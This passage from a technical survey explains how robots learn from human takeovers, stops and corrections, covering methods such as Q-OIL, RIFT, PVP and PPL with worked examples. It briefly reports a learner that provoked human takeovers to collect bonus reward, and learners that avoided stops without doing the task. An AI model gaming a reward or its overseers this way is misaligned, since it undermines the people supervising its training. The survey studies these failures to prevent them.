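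As the overseer intervenes less often, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the data and have less influence. Their influence fades gradually because earlier steps with a bonus stay in the dataset.

### One takeover in four steps

An invented example shows how the scores work. A car approaches a bend with a wall on the outside. At step 1 it drives straight, which is fine, and at step 2 it turns towards the wall. The overseer takes over, steers away at step 3 and crosses the finish line at step 4, which earns a task reward of 1. If the car had taken the bend properly at step 2, it would have finished one step earlier without help.

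Let γ = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and suppose the learner's policy has already learned to repeat all four actions. RLIF ignores the task reward. HIL-SERL's critic would learn the values in the "task reward only" column, and the last column shows the values for Q-OIL's optimistic critic.

| Action | RLIF's reward | RLIF's value | Task reward only | Bonus, one critic | Bonus, two critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
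| Step 1: car drives straight | 0 | −0.90 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Step 2: car turns towards the wall | −1 | −1.00 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Step 3: overseer steers away | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Step 4: overseer crosses the line | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Alternative at step 2: car takes the bend | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With one critic, step 3 is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, so the turn towards the wall is worth 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15. This is more than the 0.90 for taking the bend, so the learner would keep turning towards the wall. With two critics, step 3 is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10, but step 2 uses the task critic's value for the next state, which is 0.90. The turn is then worth only 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the learner prefers to take the bend.

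RLIF also scores the bend higher, because it leads to no takeover. Its −1 reward and Q-OIL's bonus never apply to the same step, so a system could use both.

The two methods still teach the car different things. RLIF penalises the car for turning towards the wall, but at step 3 it scores the overseer's steering no higher than any other action that avoids another takeover. Q-OIL favours the overseer's steering at step 3 but adds no penalty at step 2, where the mistake counts against the car only through the time it lost. If the rescue had taken no extra time, the task critic would rate the two choices at step 2 equally. If the overseer objects to near misses, only RLIF's score reflects that objection, because this task reward leaves it out.

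Q-OIL's bonus can still lead the learner to prefer a human action that isn't the best one. In this example, this happens whenever the better action's task value is less than 0.2 above the human action's. With two critics, the error is limited to a single choice and does not accumulate over a long correction.

With one critic, the bonus does accumulate, even when it is small. Teegavarapu and colleagues set the bonus b to 0.025 and the discount factor γ to 0.99 in most of their experiments. At those settings, a correction of 20 steps would add about 0.46 to the value of its first step, while finishing 20 steps later reduces the value of a task reward of 1 by at most 0.18. In a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with one critic overvalued the states it had visited and got stuck. On simulated robot tasks, success with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with one critic it fell as the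 bonus grew.

### How much the bonus helps

Teegavarapu and colleagues first tested Q-OIL with simulated overseers that intervened when progress stalled. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, Q-OIL learned faster than HIL-SERL, RLIF, HG-DAgger and several other methods, including PVP, which trains the critic to prefer the human's actions. Its lead was largest with the worst corrections. When the corrections were perfect, most methods did well and copying the corrections was competitive.

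Four people then supervised two of the simulated tasks with six methods each. Q-OIL again did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Those two methods had succeeded earlier on other tasks and with other training schedules, so the results don't contradict each other. But RLIF seems particularly likely to struggle if people take over because progress has stalled, since the action just before a takeover may then be no worse than the ones before it.

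One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other reinforcement-learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model stayed fixed while a small additional policy learned to adjust its actions. The comparison method also learned adjustments and used the same cloning term, but it had no bonus.

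| | No bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, success in 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
| Time under human control during training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success in 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
| Time under human control during training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

This is the cleanest evidence for the bonus, since the two methods otherwise learned in much the same way. But the coffee result is a difference of only four successes, and the overseer's behaviour could differ between training runs. Researchers are still studying how strongly a critic should favour human actions. For instance, *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic's values in a neighbourhood around each human action.

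### Labelling every correction as good

*π∗0.6* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its own model, gives a good example of why credit is hard to assign. A robot making espresso picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and then struggles to fit it into the machine. The mistake was in the grasp, but it only becomes apparent during the insertion. If an overseer took over at that point, RLIF would put its −1 on an insertion step and rely on the critic to trace the problem back to the grasp.

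The company's method, Recap, labels actions instead of adding a reward or penalty for takeovers. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper on the model, describe a task reward of −1 for every step until the robot succeeds, with a large extra penalty if it fails. The value of a state is then roughly minus the number of steps left. For each of the robot's own actions, Recap computes the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

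A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(sₜ₊₅₀) − V(sₜ)

If the value function predicts 400 remaining steps now and 330 after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot saved 20 steps compared with the first prediction. If it predicts 380 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −30. A bad grasp can therefore get a low score straight away if the value function predicts that it will lead to extra steps later.

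Recap labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent behaviour counts as positive. The model receives the label as part of its text input and learns to reproduce both kinds of action. When it runs, it gets the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that tended to go well instead of copying the negative examples.

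Recap always gives human corrections the positive label, whatever their estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that taking over is disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't do much for subtle qualities such as speed. Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight overseers gives further reason to doubt that experts always correct well. Recap can tolerate some bad corrections because it also learns from the robot's unaided attempts, but it cannot mark a particular correction as poor.

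Recap scores the action before a takeover like any other, with no automatic label. It uses a value function trained on the outcomes of whole episodes, including those that a person rescued, so the function could overestimate the value of states in which the robot usually needs help. Recap also computes the advantage over 50 steps, which last only about a second, so a very quick rescue could improve the score of the mistake before it.

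Recap more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. The final model made espresso for 13 hours without a break. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Output dropped after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

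It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because Amin and colleagues don't compare training with and without them on the same task. They did train the robot to fold T-shirts and shorts using only its unaided attempts. Output rose by 50% over two rounds, and the success rate passed 90% after the first. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down and succeeded 97% of the time.

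## Does avoiding interventions teach the task?

RLIF trains a learner to avoid takeovers without using the task's reward, so the learner could avoid takeovers and still fail at the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa show this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, using a simulated lunar lander and an overseer who has only an emergency stop. In one test, the overseer stops the lander only when it is descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, because there are many ways to stay away from the ground and they all avoid the stops equally well.

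### The policies an overseer never stops

The researchers describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how much of its time the learner spends taking each action in each state. Earlier steps count for more:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

These shares add up to one. Suppose φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer stops the learner for taking action a in state s. The learner's stop rate is then the sum of μ(s, a) · φ(s, a) over all states and actions. For example, if a lander spends 4% of its steps diving near the ground, and the overseer stops half of those steps and no others, its stop rate is 2%.

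Some lists of shares are impossible. For example, the lander can't spend time near the ground without first descending. These restrictions are linear, so with a finite number of states and actions the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the occupancy measures with the lowest stop rate form a face of the polytope. A face can be a corner, an edge, a side or the whole polytope. Training a learner to avoid stops doesn't favor one point on the face over another.

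Suppose the lander makes a single decision, whether to finish, hover or crash. Its occupancy measure is then the probabilities of the three actions, and the possible policies form a triangle with one action at each corner.

| What the overseer stops | Policies that avoid every stop |
|---|---|
| Hovering and crashing | The "finish" corner |
| Crashing only | The edge from "finish" to "hover" |
| Nothing | The whole triangle |

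If each state has a single best action and the overseer stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids all interventions, so avoiding them is the same as doing the task. If the overseer stops only one kind of disaster, many policies avoid intervention, including some that do nothing useful. Pronovost and colleagues call the first kind of intervention highly informative and the second weakly informative.

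Frequent stops aren't necessarily informative. If the overseer presses the button at random on half of all steps, every policy has the same stop rate, so the face is again the whole triangle.

### When avoiding stops is enough

RLIF did well in its own experiments partly because its simulated overseers were strict. Luo and colleagues had them take over whenever the learner's action was worth less than about 97% of the overseer's own, according to the reference value function. The learner therefore had few ways to avoid takeovers without making progress on the task. The initial expert recordings, 50 runs for the hopper and 10 for the walker, also gave it information about the task that it didn't have to get from takeovers.

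On the real robot, the person took over whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly, not only when something was about to break. Many people would probably also take over from a hovering lander, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that overseers tend to step in when progress stalls. But someone whose job is to prevent crashes has no reason to press an emergency stop while the lander hovers safely.

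### Adding a reward for the task

Under-specification is much less of a problem if the learner also receives a task reward. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use emergency stops only to narrow the learner's search. A stop ends the run, so the learner collects no further reward. Hovering avoids the stop but earns no reward, so the learner still has a reason to land.

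They prove that if the overseer stops the learner only in states that an expert would never visit, the best remaining policy is at least as good as the expert. If the overseer sometimes stops it in states the expert does visit, then

J(expert) − J(best remaining policy) ≤ H · (sum of h(s) over the stopped states)

Here J is total reward, H is the length of the task and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in a run. Each step earns at most 1. If the task has 100 steps and the expert's probabilities of visiting the stopped states add up to 1%, the loss is at most 1.

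Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a grid game set on a frozen lake, where the character often slips sideways. They used an automatic rule, based on where an expert went, to trigger the stops. Learning was much faster with the stops, and the final policies were only slightly worse than the best possible.

Even with a task reward, the penalty for interventions can't be too large relative to that reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps before a takeover, the last one most heavily, but only for the first few takeovers in each run, which prevents the penalties from outweighing the reward for success. Zhu and colleagues face a similar trade-off without a task reward, and note that weighting their learned intervention costs too heavily makes the policy overly conservative.

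### Staying close to a prior policy

When there is no task reward, Pronovost and colleagues' Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) gets the missing information from a prior policy, π₀, which the learner has before any stops occur. This policy could be one cloned from demonstrations that does the task only some of the time.

1. Run the current policy, starting with the prior, while the overseer watches.
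2. Score the steps as RLIF does, with −1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the policy to earn as much of this reward as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the prior.
4. Repeat until stops are rare enough.

The third step maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · [rₜ − ω · KL(π(sₜ), π₀(sₜ))]

where rₜ is the reward from step 2 and ω sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

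KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows without limit as the new policy favours actions that the prior almost never takes. The researchers' RLIF baseline sets ω to zero, which removes the prior.

RIFT uses residual Q-learning, an existing method for adapting a policy without knowing the reward behind it. Pronovost and colleagues prove that it solves the problem above. The method adds ω · log π₀(a | s) to the reward, which penalizes an action more the less likely it was under the prior. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also add an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping actions random. When ω sets the strength of that bonus too, the two terms together equal the KL penalty.

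Suppose the prior finishes with probability 0.3, hovers with probability 0.1 and crashes with probability 0.6, and the overseer stops only crashes. The entropy bonus alone makes the unstopped actions equally likely, so the learner finishes half the time and hovers the other half. With RIFT, the solution is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / ω)

where r is −1 for crashing and 0 for the other two. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof of the general formula, with runs in place of single actions. When ω is small, crashing almost disappears, and the remaining probabilities keep their old proportions: 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for finishing and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for hovering.

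| ω | Finish | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a paper on language models, interprets this kind of solution as an update on evidence. For the lander, the prior is the starting belief and the absence of a stop is the evidence. The 0.75 is the probability that the prior finishes, given that it doesn't crash.

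Finishing stays three times as likely as hovering in every row, because the stops affect both equally. If the prior had hovered three times as often as it finished, RIFT would have learned to hover 75% of the time.

The experiments use a simplified version of the prior. The lander has continuous controls, and using the prior's original probabilities made training unstable, so the researchers replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action. With ω = 0.001, the penalty is roughly 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. The controls run from −1 to 1, so setting one of them 0.5 away from the preferred action adds a penalty of about 0.05 per step, and twenty such steps add up to the penalty for one stop. This keeps the learner close to the preferred action in each state but discards any information about which action ranks second.

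### When stops bring the learner closer to an expert

Pronovost and colleagues also ask which patterns of stops should improve the learner. They measure its distance from an expert policy π* by

Ψ(π) = Σ ρ*(s) · KL(π*(s), π(s))

where ρ*(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s. They then calculate how Ψ changes if the reward for one action in one state rises slightly:

∂Ψ/∂r(s, a) = [μ_learner(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)] / α

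where α is the strength of the entropy bonus. If the learner takes the action more often than the expert does, raising its reward makes the learner less like the expert, so penalising it helps. Adding this up over all the stops gives a simple condition. A small penalty for stops moves the learner closer to the expert if

Σ φ(s, a) · μ_learner(s, a) > Σ φ(s, a) · μ_expert(s, a)

Penalising stops should help if the overseer would stop the learner more often than it would stop the expert, for example on 5% of steps rather than 1%. The overseer doesn't need to see the learner's actions, because it is enough to stop the learner in states that the learner visits more often than the expert does.

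This requirement is fairly weak, so the guarantee is limited. It holds for small changes, but RIFT keeps training, and the researchers stress that RIFT needn't converge to the expert. In the one-step example, an expert who always finishes never triggers a stop, while the prior triggers one 60% of the time, so the condition holds. Ψ falls from 1.20 to 0.29, but the learner still hovers a quarter of the time.

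### The lander, the cheetah and the walker

The experiments used simulated overseers on three tasks: the lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. The researchers first trained an optimal policy for each task with its normal reward. The overseer stopped the learner whenever

Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, learner's action) > B

where Q* is the optimal policy's value function and B is how large a mistake the overseer tolerates. On the lander, they set B to 5, 3 and 1 for interventions of low, medium and high informativeness. The priors came from behavioural cloning on the optimal policy's demonstrations. Training on the lander took 2.5 million steps, and the tests measured performance with no overseer present.

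In the main comparison on the lander, the prior succeeded about half the time. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at every level of informativeness, and its advantage was largest at the lowest level. On Half Cheetah, RIFT earned more reward than either the prior or RLIF, even when the stops contained very little information.

The researchers chose the values of B based on RLIF's performance, so the low-information setting was bound to leave the most room for improvement. The prior and the overseer also came from the same optimal policy, so the demonstrations and the stops reflected the same goal. A real overseer might want something different from whoever recorded the demonstrations.

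The best value of ω was higher when the stops were less informative, because the learner then had to rely more on the prior. A value within a factor of ten of the best was usually good enough.

The researchers then replaced the value function with simple rules, such as the one about descending too fast. Both methods learned to avoid stops, but only RIFT reached the landing area. When the researchers made the speed rule so strict that it would have stopped the expert's own landings, RIFT descended more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and some of its policies circled back to try again after a failed approach. The penalty evidently allowed behaviour that the prior had never shown.

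### Missed, mistaken and late stops

Another set of tests added random errors to the overseer's stops. A missed stop is one the overseer should have made but didn't, and a false stop interrupts acceptable behaviour. The table gives success rates.

| Probability of error | RLIF, false stops | RIFT, false stops | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
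| 80% | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

The percentages for the two kinds of error aren't on the same scale. For missed stops, the percentage is the chance of missing any given bad step, while for false stops it is the chance of at least one false stop in a whole successful run. RLIF's results also varied widely, so the rises and falls in its performance probably mean little.

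RIFT performed well despite missed stops. Missing 99% of them reduces the average penalty for a bad action from 1 to 0.01, which is still ten times as large as an ω of 0.001 and, in the one-step example, would be enough to make crashing very rare. False stops do more harm because each one ends the run, so the learner never sees what would have come next. At a false-stop rate of 99%, RIFT had almost no advantage left.

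These errors were independent from step to step. An overseer who never notices one kind of failure is a different problem, because the overseer never stops policies for failing that way, and more training won't expose them.

Slow reactions can have a similar effect. If the lander hits the ground before the overseer presses the button, there is no stop and therefore no penalty. Zhu and colleagues saw a related problem with human overseers, who sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash. A delay that still leaves time for a stop is less serious, since the critic can propagate the penalty back to earlier steps.

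### The hidden cost of ending a run

When an overseer ends a run with an emergency stop, RIFT sets the critic's target for the last step to −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from the next state. If the stop were treated as a terminal state, the target would be −1.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the difference by setting the reward for stops to zero. The learner then had no explicit reason to avoid stops and should have stayed close to the prior. But when the critic treated each stop as terminal, with no reward after it, the learner avoided stops anyway and its success rate collapsed. Ending a run early takes away all the reward the learner could still have collected, including the reward for following the prior, and this loss outweighed everything else. Ainsworth and colleagues deliberately use the same loss as their penalty, which is safer in their setting because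 the lost reward comes from doing the task.

### What RIFT cannot repair

RIFT depends on the prior containing information that the stops lack. With a randomly initialised policy as the prior, RIFT did worse than training without a prior, because the penalty kept pulling the learner back towards random behaviour. Setting ω to 100 with a useful prior also failed, because the learner barely changed.

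A prior can perform reasonably well without helping RIFT. In another test, the researchers trained the prior from scratch using only the penalty for stops. It succeeded about half the time, roughly as often as the cloned prior in the main comparison. But RIFT did not do meaningfully better with it than RLIF did alone. This prior had learned only from the overseer's stops, so staying close to it gave RIFT no new information.

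Some failures are also covered by neither the prior nor the overseer's stops. When the overseer's rule concerned only the lander's horizontal motion, RIFT sometimes crashed, because the prior was imperfect at landing and the stops did not discourage crashes in the right place.

An overseer who takes over and lands the craft would show the learner what was missing. RIFT can include those steps in its data, but only as steps without a stop, which get the same reward of 0 as hovering. RIFT therefore doesn't learn that the overseer preferred landing.

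## Can a correction be read as a preference between two behaviours?

When an overseer takes over from a hovering lander and lands it, RIFT scores the landing no higher than the hovering, while behavioural cloning treats the landing as exactly right, even if it was clumsy. It is usually safer to assume only that what the overseer did was better than what the learner was about to do, which makes the correction a preference between two behaviours. This assumption can still be false, for instance if the overseer misjudged the situation, but it holds for a clumsy landing as long as hovering would have been worse.

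### A noisy choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give this idea a general form. They treat human feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes with the true reward in mind but not perfectly. If the reward function r describes what the person wants, the probability that they choose option c from the set C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

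where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path but not a shove or the press of a button. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. Each choice is evidence about r, so the robot can update its beliefs about the reward with Bayes' rule.

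| What the person does | The options they chose from |
|---|---|
| Picks the better of two recorded paths | The two paths |
| Demonstrates the task | Every path they could have shown |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given |
| Replaces the robot's path with an improved one | The old path and the new one |
| Presses an emergency stop | Staying put from now on, or letting the robot carry on |

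The assumed set of options can change the conclusion. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and the overseer jerks it back to the middle. The learner is considering two reward functions. Under the first, only the wall matters, so a crash scores 0 and any recovery scores 2. Under the second, comfort matters too, so a crash scores 0, a jerky recovery 2 and a smooth one 4. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities for the jerky recovery:

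| Options the learner assumes | If only the wall matters | If comfort matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or jerky recovery | 88% | 88% |
| Crash, jerky recovery or smooth recovery | 47% | 12% |

With two options, the takeover fits both reward functions equally well, so the learner draws no conclusion about comfort. With three, a learner that started out undecided becomes 80% confident that the overseer doesn't care about comfort. That conclusion is wrong if the overseer was in a hurry and couldn't have managed anything smoother. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk, because the robot isn't told which options the person had in mind. Reading a correction as a preference between two behaviours means assuming the smaller set, so the learner avoids this kind of error but also learns less.

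The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If someone presses the stop button when they could have steered, this suggests that stopping was the more suitable response. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between feedback types a "meta-choice".

### Pushing the robot or moving the laptop

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applies the same kind of model to pushes on a robot arm. In its example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table and a person pushes its arm down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to the old path afterwards, so the person has to keep pushing. The paper's robot instead changes its estimate of the reward and replans during the task.

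It first bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wanted. It then compares the two paths using a list of features, such as height above the table. If Φ is the total of each feature along a path and θ holds the weight of each feature in the reward, the update is

new θ = θ + α · [Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path)]

where α is the size of the learning step. For example, if the heights add up to 12 on the planned path and 9 on the intended one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot then prefers lower paths. In the full model the person chooses from all possible paths, but an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough leaves only these two in the formula.

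Ten people with technical backgrounds tried to make the robot keep a cup upright, carry it lower or steer it clear of a laptop. They used less force and less time with the learning robot than with one that returned to its old path, and the learning robot came closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it any more predictable. The researchers had set the goals and given the robot the relevant features in advance, which made the learning problem much easier.

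If the robot lacks the right feature, it will attribute the push to the features it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes how the robot then changes its objective in ways the person never intended. The paper proposes that the robot first estimate how relevant a push is to any objective it can represent, and learn less from pushes that seem irrelevant.

A push can also be ambiguous when the robot has all the right features, because moving the arm changes many things at once. Moving it away from a laptop may also take it further from the cup next to the laptop and make its path longer. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, therefore let the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. Because only the laptop has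 moved, the edit must be about the laptop. Some preferences can only be expressed this way. For instance, no push on the robot's arm can convey that someone wants a cup on the table to be further from the laptop.

They tested this in a scene with a laptop to avoid and a harmless cup beside it. Every model trained on corrections to the robot's path learned to avoid the place where both objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. When trained instead on edits that moved the laptop, a model that describes each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper learned something close to the right rule. Two more flexible models avoided too wide an area, and an earlier method could not connect the preference to the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary people would think of moving the laptop.

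### Opposite values for two actions

Estimating a reward function and then planning with it is a roundabout way to use a comparison between two actions. In Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method that Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the algorithm sets the values of the two actions directly. While the human is in control, the learner keeps proposing actions that the car doesn't carry out. At each of these steps, a critic learns to give the human's action a value of +1 and the overridden one a value of −1, by minimising

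[Q(s, human's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, learner's action) + 1]²

The steps when the learner was driving have no such labels, so the critic uses ordinary bootstrapping with a reward of zero. This moves the value of an action towards γ times the value of the best action in the next state, which spreads the labelled values back to earlier steps. The learner then chooses the action with the highest value.

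PVP uses +1 and −1 as target values, not rewards. If they were rewards, the overridden action's value could not be computed, because the action never happened and so has no next state. The +1 would also add up over a long correction, like Q-OIL's bonus with a single critic, so the learner could earn more by driving badly and provoking a takeover. Peng and colleagues tried these rewards in a preliminary experiment, and the learner did provoke takeovers this way. With PVP, the human's action has a value of about 1 however long the correction lasts.

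This doesn't remove the problem completely. The learner's last action before a takeover can still receive a value near 1, because the best action in the next state is the human's. Its similarity to the overridden actions in nearby states, which the critic has learned to score at −1, presumably lowers that value.

Expanding the squares shows how PVP relates to a preference. With Q_h for the value of the human's action and Q_n for the learner's, the loss is

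2(Q_n − Q_h) + Q_h² + Q_n² + 2

The first term expresses the preference, since it falls as the gap between the two actions' values grows. The squares keep the values from growing without limit. In the CARLA driving simulator, a version that kept the preference but dropped the squares succeeded in 27% of test drives, compared with 73% for PVP.

In another simulator, MetaDrive, the car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic. After 40,000 steps of training with a human overseer, PVP succeeded 86% of the time. Intervention-weighted regression reached 47% and HG-DAgger 5%, both with slightly more training. Without bootstrapping, which spreads the values to other steps, PVP's success rate fell to 22%. The researchers ran few repetitions with human overseers, but the gaps are large.

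### Extending a correction into predicted states

PVP labels actions only in the states where the human was driving. If the human takes over early, those states are mostly safe, and the data contain no comparisons for the dangerous states further along. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

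1. Once a second, or every ten steps, the program predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its proposed action, and draws the path on the overseer's screen.
2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the overseer takes over.
3. At each step under human control, the program records the human's action a⁺ and the action a⁻ that the learner would have taken. It also predicts the next L states that the car would have reached by repeating a⁻.
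4. It stores the preference "a⁺ is better than a⁻" for the current state and for each of the L predicted states.
5. It trains the policy on these preferences and on the human's actions in the states where the human really drove.

The training loss has one term for each kind of data:

−log σ(β · [log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)]) − log π(a | s)

The first term applies to the stored preferences and comes from Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for training language models to translate. It shrinks as the policy makes a⁺ more likely relative to a⁻. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The second term is the usual behavioural cloning loss on the human's real actions a.

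The human never chose an action in the predicted states, so PPL assumes the same correction would still be the better choice there. Suppose the overseer steers ten degrees left when the car is a second away from a wall. Slightly closer to the wall, twenty degrees might be ideal, but ten is still better than carrying on. Even closer, ten degrees may not prevent the crash, so the comparison means little.

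This creates a trade-off in L, which Cai and colleagues call the preference horizon. They prove that, for a small enough β and under some assumptions about how much actions can differ,

J(human) − J(learner) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

where J is total reward and O(…) hides constant factors. ε is the remaining training error on the preferences. δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from those the human and the learner would have produced in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the data are from those the learner visits. A longer horizon covers more of the states where the learner is likely to end up, so it reduces δ_dist, but it also makes the comparisons less accurate and increases δ_pref. In MetaDrive, performance peaked at L = 4, or less than half a second ahead. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

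The prediction can be fairly crude. Replacing the simulator's forecast with a simple model of car motion, in which all other traffic stood still, reduced the success rate only from 81% to 78%.

### The driving test

Five students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised the learner in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with PPL. The researchers then tested each policy on new roads without human supervision.

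| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 2,900 |
| PVP | 46% | 4,900 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 23% | 5,200 |
| EIL | 1% | 6,900 |
| Human driver | 95% | – |

PPL did best with the least human effort. But the test favours methods that learn quickly, since PVP reached 86% in its own study with four times as much training.

EIL's 1% is surprisingly low for a method that also learns from both the takeover and the correction. One likely reason is that it counts the learner's last steps before a takeover as bad. When an overseer takes over because of a forecast, those steps may have been fine, because the bad driving hasn't happened yet. In a further test, a simulated overseer applied the same forecast-based rule to every method, and EIL reached only 11%. But in a simulated table-wiping task from the same paper, EIL reached 53%, close to PVP's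 58%, so early takeovers don't always make it fail.

With the simulated overseer, PPL reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. PPL's advantage therefore can't come only from showing people a forecast.

### Why the preferences need an anchor

Cai and colleagues also tested PPL with parts removed one at a time, again using MetaDrive, a simulated overseer and 10,000 steps. The overseer itself succeeded about 83% of the time.

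| Training signal | Success rate | Steps under the overseer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and preferences | 81% | 1,800 |
| Imitation only | 42% | 2,000 |
| Preferences only | 4% | 5,800 |
| Copying a⁺ in the predicted states | 36% | 1,900 |
| Both, with a random action in place of a⁻ | 38% | 2,300 |
| Both, with a random action in place of a⁺ | 45% | 2,200 |

It is roughly right to conclude from the first three rows that a learner needs both a demonstration and an evaluation. However, each preference already contains both an action to favour and an action to avoid, and it lacks information about all the other actions.

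Suppose one policy chooses the human's action 90% of the time, the overridden action 9% and something else 1%. A second policy chooses the human's action 2% of the time, the overridden action 0.2% and something else 97.8%. Both make the human's action ten times as likely as the overridden one, so they have the same preference loss, even though the second policy rarely chooses the human's action. The imitation term is about 0.1 for the first policy and 3.9 for the second. The squared terms in PVP's loss have a similar effect because they tie the values to fixed numbers.

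The fourth row is the best evidence for the weaker reading of a correction, because it shows that an action borrowed from a neighbouring state is often a poor target but still better than the learner's own. When the learner treated the human's action as the right one in the predicted states, it did slightly worse than when it ignored those states. When it treated the same action only as better than its own, and still imitated the human in the real states, its success rate nearly doubled.

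The last two rows show that the content of the comparison matters too. A random a⁻ gives the learner no information about what it was doing wrong, and the preferences no longer help. These results all come from one driving simulator, and they also depend on the form of the loss. With two other preference losses, the full method fell to 35% and 32%. With a third, DPO, it reached 80%, but DPO needs a reference policy, which the researchers trained on 10,000 steps of demonstrations.

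*From Action Labels to Sets* treats a correction as something between an exact target and a comparison. Its method, CLIC, uses each correction to define a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from that set. A single set may still contain poor actions, but further corrections narrow it. In simulations and on real robots, CLIC performed about as well as the best existing methods when corrections were accurate and better when they were noisy.

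### Preferences on a real robot

PPL relies on a guess about what the human would do in states the car never reached. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guess by comparing two movements that start from the same state. The overseer wears a headset that shows the robot's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds as a coloured trail in the room. After a takeover, the policy keeps producing plans, which appear in the headset but don't move the robot. The method pairs each plan that the overseer sees and doesn't accept with the movement the robot actually made over the same 1.5 seconds, and treats the actual movement as the better of the two.

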